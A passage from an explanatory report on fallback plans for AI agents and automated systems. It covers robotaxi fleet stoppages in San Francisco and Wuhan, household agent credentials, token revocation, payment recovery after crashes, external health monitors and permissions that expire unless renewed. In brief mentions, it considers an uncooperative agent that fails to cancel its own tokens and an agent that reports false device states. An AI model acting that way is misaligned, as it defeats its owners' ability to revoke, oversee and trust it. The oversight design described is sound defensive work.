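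Ten seconds is longer than most drivers need in experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of those experiments put drivers in an urgent situation. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over without time pressure, individual responses took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their response times varied more.

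These times also measure only how long the driver takes to begin acting. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover. Drivers in experiments know they are in a test, and someone who has dozed off on a real motorway could take much longer. The car therefore still needs to be able to stop safely by itself, even with a fallback-ready driver.

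New UN rules would apply this principle more widely. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations notice dated July 30 (2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the framework separates systems that need a fallback user from those that don't. If a required fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

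That condition can be better or worse depending on where the car stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that allows several ways to stop, from halting in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In every case the car should end up stationary with its parking brake on. Stopping in the lane may be the only option after a serious failure, but it leaves the passengers in traffic and blocks the vehicles behind them.

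Smith, a law professor who has worked on the standard definitions of automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a minimal risk condition should have to meet a minimum level of safety. If a car stops in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't stop, Smith would arguably class it as level 3, which depends on a person as its fallback, instead of level 4, which doesn't. This matters to buyers and riders because a car without a driver may still need a person to get it moving again.

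### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark while driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, were on the streets. Waymo (2026) reported to California's transport regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It logged 1,593 of their stops, each lasting at least two minutes, as needing outside help.

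Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic light on their own by treating it as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

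A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once every 30 minutes of driving, about 27 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout, each car might ask three times as often, once every ten minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only 400 cars moving, because those cars alone produce 40 requests a minute. At any moment, the other half of the fleet is stopped, with each car waiting about ten minutes for an answer.

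Stopped cars can also block each other, as Smith saw in pictures of the jams, so the staff may have to free particular cars first. Shortly after the event, Smith suggested three possible causes: lost wireless connections, advice from remote workers that the cars wouldn't accept, and poor handling of excess requests. Waymo's account supports the third.

According to Waymo's filing, the first lights went out around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55. More than 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that someone had to retrieve a vehicle in at least 63 cases. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area.

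The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others held up fire crews at the burning substation and at a second fire, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

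Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers doesn't clear the cars already on the road. Neither side's figures show how much of the congestion the cars caused. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops were ordinary waits in traffic, while SFMTA believes its own count is too low because staff were too busy to record everything.

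Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car is at a confusing junction, but it fails when hundreds of cars need the same remote workers at once, a common-cause failure. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell all its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request confirmation less often. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

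Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers opened the door and got out. The Republic reported that others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some passengers waited up to two hours. Police knew of no injuries, though videos appeared to show other cars hitting some of the robotaxis from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

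Wuhan's lights were working, so the fault probably lay with the cars or the systems supporting them. While the investigation was still under way, analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) guessed that a communication or software problem had triggered each car's safe stop, and that the designers might not have planned for many cars stopping together. China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars a few weeks later and has since proposed road-safety rules for them, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

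Waymo had already made fixes for dark traffic lights when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026. Several of its cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

The draft UN regulation includes a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance on that paragraph that was still under revision in May 2026. Requiring each car to avoid blocking traffic would help, but the cases in San Francisco and Wuhan suggest that regulators also need to test what happens when a whole fleet stops.

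These cases affect the example household even if it never buys a self-driving car. In a long power cut, the second adult may have to go somewhere with electricity before the breathing machine's battery runs out. A robotaxi is a poor choice because the same power cut could stop the robotaxis and block the roads for ambulances. The household should plan to leave in its own car or with the neighbour while the battery still has several hours left.

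## Fallback modes for accounts, payments and work

If the agent stops, a heat pump can hold 18°C until someone comes home, but a half-finished purchase has no equivalent safe setting. The money may have left the bank while the seller waits for a confirmation, and neither the bank nor the seller knows that the agent has stopped.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo messages it has sent, payments it has completed or records it has changed. This is true at all six places where Perez says someone could halt a running agent, from the model to the power supply. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes.

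The fallback for digital work is usually a person, who must be able to log in, see what the agent left unfinished and know what is due next.

### Who holds which credentials

The example household's agent logs in with the owner's passwords, so most companies can't tell the agent from the owner. It would be safer for the owner to keep every recovery method and the root login, which can change the password and remove other users. The agent should have its own identity, with permissions that cover only its tasks and expire on a set date.

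Standards for identifying AI agents and authorizing them to act for people are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST, the US standards agency, to help access systems distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the person it acts for. The project would start with companies and might cover individuals' agents later. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that, in response to a related NIST inquiry, the login company Okta and others called for separate agent identities, limited permissions and very fast revocation.

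A household can already do some of this where a company allows a second user or limited access.

| Account | What the owner keeps | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Password, recovery codes, recovery address | Permission to read and draft; the owner approves mail to new recipients |
| Bank | Full login and the right to add payees | View-only access, and a separate card with a monthly limit |
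| Lock maker | Main account | A guest user that expires after 90 days |
| Password manager | Master password | A separate vault with only the logins it needs |
| Employer | The owner's work login | Nothing, unless the employer issues the agent an account |

If a company offers only one login, the owner has to either share it with the agent or do the task by hand. For a bank, doing it by hand is usually better. A permission that expires while the owner is in hospital also causes an outage, so the owner should spread expiry dates out and put them in the calendar.

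NIST's login guidelines recommend at least two separate ways into each account. They also describe recovery codes that people print or write down and store offline. Each code works once, and the service then has to issue a new one. Some services also let a trusted person receive a recovery code, and the household could choose the neighbour who holds the spare key.

Companies keep emergency access accounts that nobody uses in normal times. Microsoft advises organisations to have at least two, to give them a different login method from everyday accounts, and to store their credentials in separate fireproof safes. It also recommends setting an alert for every use and testing the accounts at least every 90 days.

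In the household, this could be a second administrator login for the home server and the password manager, opened with a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. One key could stay in a sealed envelope at home and another with the neighbour. If a service doesn't allow a second administrator, the household has to rely on printed recovery codes instead. The second adult also needs their own access to shared money, preferably through a joint account, because using the owner's bank login may break the bank's terms.

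### What revoking a permission stops

When an owner clicks "Allow" to connect an agent to a mailbox, the connection usually uses OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. The mail company gives the agent's software two tokens, strings of characters that represent the permission. The software sends the access token with each request and, when it expires, uses the longer-lasting refresh token to get a new one.

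*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way to cancel these tokens. A company that follows it must be able to cancel refresh tokens and is encouraged to do the same for access tokens. Some companies check every access token against a central record, so they can reject a cancelled one almost at once. Others use self-contained tokens that their servers accept without checking such a record, so a token can keep working after being cancelled, until it expires.

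*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud suppliers, recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:50 and the owner revokes its permission at 10:00, the agent may still be able to use it to read and send mail until 10:50. If money is at risk, the owner should also freeze the agent's card.

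The owner should revoke the permission on the mail company's account page. Deleting the agent's app may not be enough, because under the 2013 standard the app sends the mail company the request to cancel the token. A crashed app or an uncooperative agent may never send that request.

Even a successful revocation leaves a lot in place.

| What the agent did earlier | What happens after the owner revokes its mail permission | What the owner has to do |
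|---|---|---|
| Sent an email or accepted an invitation | The recipient still relies on it | Write to the recipient |
| Scheduled a bank transfer | The bank still sends the money | Cancel it in the bank's app |
| Logged in somewhere with a password | The agent may stay logged in | Change the password and sign out all devices |
| Created a door code | The code still opens the door | Delete it in the lock maker's app |
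| Connected to other accounts | Those permissions continue | Revoke each one separately |
| Copied mail into its memory | The provider still has the copy | Ask the provider to delete it |

Email should normally come first, since the agent could otherwise read the reset links for the other accounts.

### A deposit without a booking

On Monday, March 1, the agent is booking a step-free holiday cottage. The cottage's website will hold the dates until 6 p.m. on Wednesday for a €200 deposit, but the guest still has to confirm the booking. The agent pays the deposit, then stops working before it records the payment or confirms.

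The owner's next step depends on what the agent wrote down before it acted. The agent's last log entry, which has no result after it, is "2:04 p.m. Sending €200 deposit for cottage. Request number 7F31. Hold ends Wednesday, 6 p.m."

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, handles a crash according to how far the action had got. If the log has no entry for the payment, the agent never sent it and the owner can start again. If the payment is logged as ready but definitely not sent, the owner can cancel the entry. If the request may have gone out, as it may have here, the outcome stays unknown until a receipt or an inquiry to the other company settles it.

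The request number prevents the agent from paying twice when it comes back online. Stripe, which processes payments for online sellers, describes its version in *Advanced error handling*. Software attaches a unique number, called an idempotency key, to each payment. If it sends the same request again with the same number, Stripe returns the first result instead of charging the card again. The software has to save the number before it sends the payment, or it may generate a new one after a restart.

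This protection is temporary because Stripe may delete the numbers after 24 hours, and repeating the request could then cause a second charge. An agent that recovers on Monday evening can safely repeat the request, but one that recovers on Wednesday must first check what happened to the original.

Some services don't accept a request number. An agent can instead check whether the payment has arrived and pay again only if it hasn't, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (2026) proves that this can fail. A payment that never went through and one that is slow to appear look the same at first. An agent that is certain to retry a failed payment within, say, two hours will therefore also pay again when the original payment is merely delayed, if the delay is long enough. Waiting longer makes a double payment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

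The owner faces the same uncertainty without the help of the request number, because a new bank transfer has no connection to the old request. The safest course is to:

1. Look for the €200 in the card account, including pending payments.
2. Contact the cottage, quote the request number and ask whether the deposit has arrived.
3. Confirm or cancel the booking in writing before 6 p.m. on Wednesday.
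4. Add the result to the log, so that the agent doesn't book again when it returns.

If neither the bank nor the cottage can find the payment by Wednesday afternoon, the owner has to choose between losing the dates and possibly paying another €200.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested both parts of this process by interrupting agents' actions. When agents crashed and tried again, simpler systems repeated the action 117 times out of 200. A system with a log, request numbers and a check on the outcome repeated none. With the check turned off, it still repeated none, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, nobody could tell from the system whether the action had happened. The request number would protect the household from a second charge, but the household wouldn't know whether its cottage was booked. Xu used 24 constructed cases, so real failure rates could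 be quite different.

A second agent could take over instead of the owner. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests giving the new agent the log and the partial results. It shouldn't run the task again from the start, because a language model may make different choices the second time and book a different cottage. But continuing a half-done task is risky too, even when the completed steps are known. In the recorded runs that *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined, about one in four continuations broke a requirement of the task. A person should approve the next step whenever money is involved.

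The expiry time limits the damage if nobody acts, because the cottage dates become available again on Wednesday evening. The agent can set expiry times on its own promises too. If it had told the plumber that Thursday's visit was cancelled unless confirmed by Wednesday evening, the plumber wouldn't have been left outside a locked door.

As a related safeguard, Perez proposes a legally required delay before an agent's instruction takes irreversible effect. Banks would hold certain transfers, for example, and deleted files would stay recoverable. Perez would limit the delay to actions that could do serious harm and exempt cases where waiting is dangerous. An owner can get part of the benefit now by delaying outgoing email and requiring approval for new payees.

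### What is due, and when someone has to start

As with the heating schedule, the best fallback for a regular payment is to store it where it runs without the agent. A standing order at the bank will keep paying the rent, and many pharmacies can repeat an order automatically. The remaining tasks belong on a commitment list, which records each promise or payment, its deadline and how long it takes to complete.

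As with the breathing-machine supplies in an 18-day outage, what counts is the last day on which someone can start, so the household should sort the list by that date. For the outage on March 1, it might look like this:

| Commitment | Deadline | Time needed | Last day to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or cancel the cottage | March 3 | An hour | March 3 |
| Order medicine | March 11, when it runs out | Seven days | March 4 |
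| Pay the carer's wages | March 5 | One working day | March 4 |
| Pay the rent | March 8 | One working day | March 5 |
| Object to a tax bill | March 19 | Ten days, with paperwork and post | March 9 |
| Answer routine mail | None | Varies | None |

The cottage is first on the list but matters least, so someone with only an hour free that week should order the medicine and accept losing the cottage deposit. Legal deadlines need particular care because a court or tax office may not accept a broken agent as an excuse.

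Each morning the agent should put the list in a plain-text summary, which opens on almost any device, and send it to both adults' phones. It should also save a copy in a folder where it can add files but can't change or delete them. A short version could look like this:

```
Monday, March 1, 6:00 a.m.

By March 4, the person should start the medicine order with City Pharmacy (customer 2217) and the EUR 480 payment to the carer, which is due March 5. They should start the EUR 1,100 rent payment, due March 8, by March 5, and the tax objection, due March 19, by March 9. The papers for the objection are in the blue folder.

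UNFINISHED
Holiday cottage: comparing two. Nothing paid yet.

PROMISED TO OTHERS
Plumber, Thursday 9:00. Someone must open the door.

WILL HAPPEN WITHOUT THE AGENT
Mar 10  Electricity EUR 95, direct debit.

CHANGED SINCE YESTERDAY
New door code for plumber. Ends Thursday noon.

NEEDS THE OWNER
Approve car insurance by Mar 12.
```

The summary contains no passwords or door codes, since someone may read it over the owner's shoulder or find a lost phone. A daily summary can also go out of date, as this one did when the agent paid the deposit eight hours after writing it. The agent should therefore copy its log entry to the summary's folder before every payment or promise. The bank and the pharmacy can send alerts straight to the owner, who can use them to spot anything the agent left out.

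### Records the agent cannot reach

An agent that manages someone's files can delete or alter them, and stopping it later won't restore them. Perez proposes a legal right to a vault, which would hold usable copies of a person's critical medical and financial records that the agent cannot access. American rules already let patients obtain their medical records. A similar rule for financial data was on hold in the courts and under review when Perez wrote. None of these rules requires anyone to keep a separate copy.

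The household can make its own vault with two encrypted drives, one at home and one with the neighbour. The drives should hold prescriptions, the breathing machine's settings, a year of bank statements, tax returns, insurance policies and the lease. A person has to copy the files, because the agent can access any drive that stays plugged into a computer it controls. The owner should also open a few files from each drive now and then. Perez similarly recommends that institutions test their offline copies by restoring records from them.

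### Moving to another agent

A household that changes agents needs the old agent's memory as well as the records. The owner should export the memory every month, while the agent still works, and store the file with the daily summaries.

EU law partly helps with this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can get the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. They can also have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. European regulators count a person's activity history as data they provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from it. The medicine times the owner told the agent would qualify, while the agent's guess that the owner pays bills late when travelling probably would not. A separate right of access covers such guesses,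 but it doesn't entitle the owner to move them in a reusable format. The second adult can request data about themselves separately.

The EU's Data Act, which has mostly applied since September 2025, adds a right to the data that connected products generate. The owner could ask the heat pump's maker for the pump's usage data, or have the maker send it to another company. The act also covers virtual assistants when they interact with such products.

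Neither law requires the old provider to transfer working permissions, or the new provider to understand the old agent's memory. A company also normally has a month to answer a data protection request, and the medicine in the example would have run out by then.

The new agent should begin with read-only access while the owner compares its list of commitments with the old agent's. The owner can then move one task at a time, revoking the old agent's permission for that task before giving the new agent control, because two agents with permission to pay the carer might both do so.

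### The employer's side

The employer decides what an agent may do with work accounts, even though the owner decides what it may do at home. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* advises companies to state whether staff may use such agents with work logins or data, and to be very conservative by default. Any approved trial should use a separate account with restricted permissions and a dedicated device or virtual machine. A person should confirm risky steps, such as sending mail outside the company or deleting data.

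These rules also protect the household. An employer can cut off an agent's access to work accounts at any time, and the owner can't restore it. If a separate agent runs the house, the heating and the bills aren't affected. Some employers can remotely erase an employee's phone if it holds work data, which in the example household would delete the car key. Because people often lose their work email on the day they leave a job, it should never be the recovery address for anything at home.

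Work commitments belong in the employer's calendar and task system, where a colleague can find them. The household's daily summary shouldn't include them, since the second adult has no right to see client names. The owner and the manager should agree in advance on who covers urgent work and which tasks can wait.

Fallback plans for work should also be realistic about how much one person can do without the agent. Suppose the agent answers 60 work messages a day and the owner can manage 25. An outage as long as the Fable 5 withdrawal, which covered about 12 working days, would leave about 420 messages unanswered. Colleagues are unlikely to have time for that many, so the owner needs to tell their manager on the first day which work will stop.

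## Detecting failure, switching to the fallback and switching back

The owner can warn a manager on the first day of an outage only if someone notices that the agent has stopped. People notice within seconds when a kitchen speaker stops responding, but they may not notice an unpaid bill for weeks. The household therefore needs an automatic monitor that detects failures and switches functions to their fallbacks, and a procedure for returning control to the agent afterwards.

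### A monitor outside the agent

The monitor can be a short script on the home hub. At a fixed interval it runs a health check, in which it sends the agent a request and waits a set time, called the timeout, for a correct answer. If none arrives, the monitor counts a miss. After several misses in a row, it changes the level of control, for example by letting the hub's stored schedule run the heating. One correct answer resets the count to zero.

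The agent can't monitor itself, because a crashed agent can't report the crash and a fault that affects a model's answers may also affect its checks on them. Levy and Berger (2026) built an AI auditor for agents that office staff create without programming. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, they concede that their auditor is vulnerable to the same model changes and tool failures it looks for in other agents. The household's monitor should therefore work without a language model, the provider's servers or the agent's login. It also needs its own way to alert people, such as a hallway chime and a text message to both adults.

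A monitor in the house can't easily tell a failed agent from a failed internet connection. This makes little difference for the heating, since the agent can't control the heat pump in either case. It matters much more for bills, because if only the connection has failed, the agent may still be paying them from the provider's servers, and a spare agent that took over could pay them twice. The monitor should therefore also test an unrelated website. If that fails too, the hub should take over only the devices in the house.

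The hub can send a short message every hour to an outside service that texts both adults when the messages stop, so they find out if the hub itself fails.

A greeting is a poor health check, since a Dot that has used up its daily allowance can still chat. A better check is to ask the agent for the hallway temperature and compare its answer with the hub's reading. This tests the model, the provider, the login and the device maker's cloud together. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, running one every minute would cost about $43 a month. The household could instead check for a simple response every minute and run the full test every hour.

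### How many misses to wait for

Suppose the monitor checks every 60 seconds, allows 5 seconds for an answer and switches after three misses. The longest delay occurs when the agent fails just after passing a check. The next three checks start 60, 120 and 180 seconds later, and the last one times out after another 5 seconds:

3 × 60 + 5 = 185 seconds

Waiting for three misses in a row keeps a single lost message from triggering a switch. Suppose each check has an independent 1% chance of failing while the agent is working normally. The chance of three misses in a row is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one check a minute, or 525,600 a year, the household would see about one false switch every two years.

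| Misses before switching | Longest delay | False switches, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 seconds | About 14 a day |
| 2 | 125 seconds | About one a week |
| 3 | 185 seconds | About one every two years |
| 4 | 245 seconds | About one every 190 years |

The last column is optimistic because real failures cluster. A weak Wi-Fi signal or a busy server usually makes several checks in a row fail. Suppose 1% of checks still fail overall, but each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next check. Runs of three or more misses then occur nearly twice a day. A router that takes five minutes to restart would trigger every setting in the table. The owner should record misses for a few weeks and count the runs before choosing a setting.

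The delay also has to be short compared with each function's time to harm.

| Function | Time to harm | Effect of a 185-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Minutes | Too long; the alarm has to sound without waiting for a switch |
| Closing the water valve in an empty house | Minutes to hours | At 20 litres a minute, about 60 litres on the floor; the valve's own sensor should act first |
| Getting indoors on a winter night | Hours | An unpleasant wait, unless the person has a key |
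| Heating in a hard frost | Hours | None; the hub could wait for ten misses, or about ten minutes |
| Paying bills | Days to weeks | None; a person can decide whether to switch |

A drone has much less time. PX4, an open-source autopilot, can take instructions from an outside computer as long as that computer sends it a signal at least twice a second. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, if the signals fall below that rate, the autopilot leaves Offboard mode after a timeout and tries to land or carries out another preset action.

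Companies sometimes switch to the fallback when the error rate reaches a set percentage. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives the examples of 50% errors within 60 seconds, or five timeouts in a row. A percentage suits a company whose agents make thousands of requests, but a household agent might make only one request in a minute, so a single error would count as a 100% error rate.

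Waiting for repeated failures before sending an alert works badly for jobs that run rarely. By default, the personal agent OpenClaw sends a failure alert after two failed runs in a row and disables a recurring job after ten, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. A monthly order of breathing-machine supplies could take two months to fail twice. The owner should have such a job send an alert on the first failure, early enough for someone to phone the supplier.

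### A telescope with four levels

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with this kind of monitor. The system has been in place since April 2026 at a coastal solar telescope in China used to watch for space weather. Three small agents examine the image quality, the clouds and the active regions of the Sun. A language model weighs their advice and decides what the telescope should observe.

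| Level | What controls the telescope | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model on remote servers, with advice drawn from past observations | Normal operation |
| 1 | A model on a local computer, with plain data summaries from the three agents | The remote model is unreachable |
| 2 | The older control system, which follows fixed rules | The local model fails too |
| 3 | Human observers | Nothing automatic works |

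A separate component keeps testing the remote model. After three failures in a row, each with a 5-second timeout, it moves the system to Level 1 without restarting anything and logs the time. The switch takes less than 60 seconds, one cycle of the monitor, so the three tests must run close together. This is faster than the household's 185 seconds, but a network fault of 20 or 30 seconds could make all three tests fail. The household's checks would all fail only if a fault lasted about two minutes.

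Level 2 is the strongest part of the design because it uses the rule-based system that had already run the telescope for two and a half years when the team added the agent. Level 1 is less certain because the station doesn't yet have the hardware to test the local model properly. The team ran most of its other tests on archived observations, and the paper doesn't report how often the telescope has changed levels in service.

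The telescope also has safeguards at every level against bad commands from a model. The older control system checks each command against physical limits, and the instruments check it again. Electronic and mechanical stops are the last barrier.

### Preventing repeated switching

The telescope returns to Level 0 after one successful call to the remote model. This is reasonable after a clean outage, but a recovering service often works only some of the time.

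Suppose the household used the same rule and half of its checks failed one afternoon. With one check a minute, three misses in a row would take 14 minutes on average, and the next success would take only two. Control of the heating would pass from the agent to the hub and back almost four times an hour. If the agent's target was 20°C and the hub's scheduled target was 18°C, the heat pump would receive a new target every few minutes. Each handover could also cause a command to be lost or repeated.

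Repeated switching made the large Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 worse. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* reports that new servers came into use before their network settings arrived. As a result, health checks on the equipment that spreads traffic across servers alternately failed and passed, although the equipment was healthy. The system kept removing equipment and putting it back, which overloaded the health checks and triggered more removals. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic switching for four and a half hours. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove at once.

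A waiting period prevents most repeated switching. If the household requires ten successful checks in a row before the agent regains control of the heating, a service that fails half of its checks would take about 34 hours on average to qualify, while a healthy one would take little more than ten minutes. An extra ten minutes on the fallback does almost no harm, so the return can be much slower than the switch away. The monitor can also stop switching after three changes in a day and wait for a person to reset it.

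The right waiting period depends on the device. PX4 requires at least one second of steady signals before it hands over a drone. Bender's *EEBUS* describes a home car charger that drops to a preset power level when it loses contact with its energy manager, the device that shares electricity among appliances. The owner can set the minimum time at this level to between two and 24 hours. This keeps the charger from quickly returning to full power while nothing is coordinating the house's electricity use.

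People in the house need to know about every switch. AWS warns against fallbacks that give users worse results without notice, and Bainbridge similarly wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The hallway display could show, "Agent unavailable since 6:40. Heating follows the wall schedule. Use your key for the door." The hub should also record which level handled each action, as AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends for companies. This record would show if the agent never switched back from its fallback, as happened to Cosmic's customers after the Fable 5 withdrawal.

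### Catching wrong answers

Checking only for missing answers won't detect a system that still answers but does so badly. AWS's customer support site had a fallback in case an account-information system failed to respond. During the October 2025 outage, that system responded with invalid data, so the fallback didn't start and the site turned away legitimate customers.

Levy and Berger describe how the legal department of a large aerospace company had begun to use an agent built by its own staff for sensitive work. When somebody asked how they would know if it stopped working correctly, nobody had an answer. Levy and Berger propose a readiness contract, a list of conditions an agent must meet before people rely on it. The conditions include current permissions, working tools, correct answers to sample requests and a named person responsible for repairs.

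The household can write 20 sample requests and store the correct answer for each. Every night, and after any change of model, the hub sends them to the agent, which plans a response to each without carrying it out. For "Lock up and warm the car at seven", the plan must include locking the door immediately and heating the car at seven in the morning. The hub can compare the device, action and time in each plan with the stored answer without using a language model.

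Twenty questions will usually catch a large fault. If a fault spoils 16% of answers, all 20 will still be correct only about 3% of the time (0.84^20). If it spoils only 1%, all 20 will be correct 82% of the time, and a week of nightly tests would miss the fault about a quarter of the time. A healthy model also gets some questions wrong, so the hub should compare each night's score with the usual one and repeat a failed question before raising an alarm. When a test can't run, the hub should record the result as unknown, as Levy and Berger's auditor does with anything it can't verify.

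Their evidence is limited. The auditor reached the expected finding in six scenarios, but the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings. The exercise showed that the method is workable but did not measure how many real faults it would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

Limits on unusual actions catch some of the mistakes that test questions miss. The hub can hold the main agent to the same temperature limits as the small local model. It can also reject a fourth command to unlock the front door within an hour, or any command to a device that the agent has never used. These limits apply to every command, even when the agent has passed all its health checks. They can't catch an ordinary action at the wrong time, such as unlocking the front door in the afternoon when no visitor is expected.

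Independent sensors can show whether an action had the right result, even if the agent reports false device states. A cheap thermometer can send its reading straight to the hub, a contact sensor can show whether the front door is shut, and a water meter can show whether the flow stopped after the valve closed. If the living room stays below the household's 16°C minimum, the hub can return the heating to its stored schedule even if the agent reports 20°C.

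Sensors can also give wrong readings. A thermometer in direct sunlight may show 30°C in a cold room. If a sensor reading conflicts with what the agent reports, the hub should alert someone. It should switch to the fallback automatically only where the fallback is harmless, as it usually is for heating.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

The monitor described so far has to act to remove the agent from control. If it crashes together with the agent, nothing stops commands already on their way. With expiring authority, the agent's permission instead ends automatically unless something renews it.

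*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes giving groups of AI agents credentials that lapse unless a regular signal, or heartbeat, renews them. A system can check without a network whether a credential is still valid. More simply, the household's hub could accept the agent's commands for 15 minutes at a time and renew this permission every three minutes if the agent has passed its latest health check. If the permission lapsed, the hub would ignore the agent and run its own schedule.

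*Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 72 dealt with an agent's authority, and almost none offered a way to cancel a permission while the agent was running or let it expire with age. Most home products don't offer one either, so the household can limit permissions this way only for devices that the agent reaches through the hub. The lock maker's cloud, for example, will keep accepting the agent's commands if the agent has a separate login there.

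A 15-minute permission should also limit how many actions the agent can take, for example by letting it unlock a door only twice. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay in cancelling a permission can allow about 6,000 unauthorized calls in a fast system. A household agent works more slowly, but at one action a second it could still take 900 actions before the permission expired.

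*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a time-limited permission can also outlast its task or expire halfway through it. If people have to renew permissions too often, they get tired of the requests and grant a broad approval to make them stop. The hub can renew routine permissions automatically and ask a person to renew only those with serious consequences, such as permission to pay someone new.

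Renewal also creates a single point of failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an outage in which servers had to keep renewing their membership with a central service. When that service became overloaded, healthy servers couldn't renew in time and stopped serving customers. A related problem occurred later, in October 2025. After the original fault ended, AWS had so many lapsed permissions to renew that new ones expired before the work was finished and went back in the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and selectively restart machines to clear the backlog.

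A house has too few devices to cause a queue like that, but a crashed hub would still cut the agent off from all of them. The permission should last longer than the hub takes to restart. Smoke alarms, the breathing machine and the inside door handle should never depend on it.

### Commands that run hours late

When a system recovers, it may carry out instructions that have been waiting since it failed. In the October 2025 AWS outage, the component that collected waiting messages for one service didn't restart when the database recovered. Engineers restored the component at 4:40 a.m. and cleared the backlog by 6 a.m., about six hours after the outage began. Carrying out an instruction late can be dangerous if it opens a door, though it does little harm if it produces a monthly report.

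Nous Research's *Cron Internals* explains how Hermes, a personal agent, handles missed scheduled jobs. A recurring job has a grace period of half its usual interval, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. If the agent returns within that period, it runs the job late. After that, by default it skips the backlog and runs the job once, however late. It drops a one-off job that is more than two minutes late.

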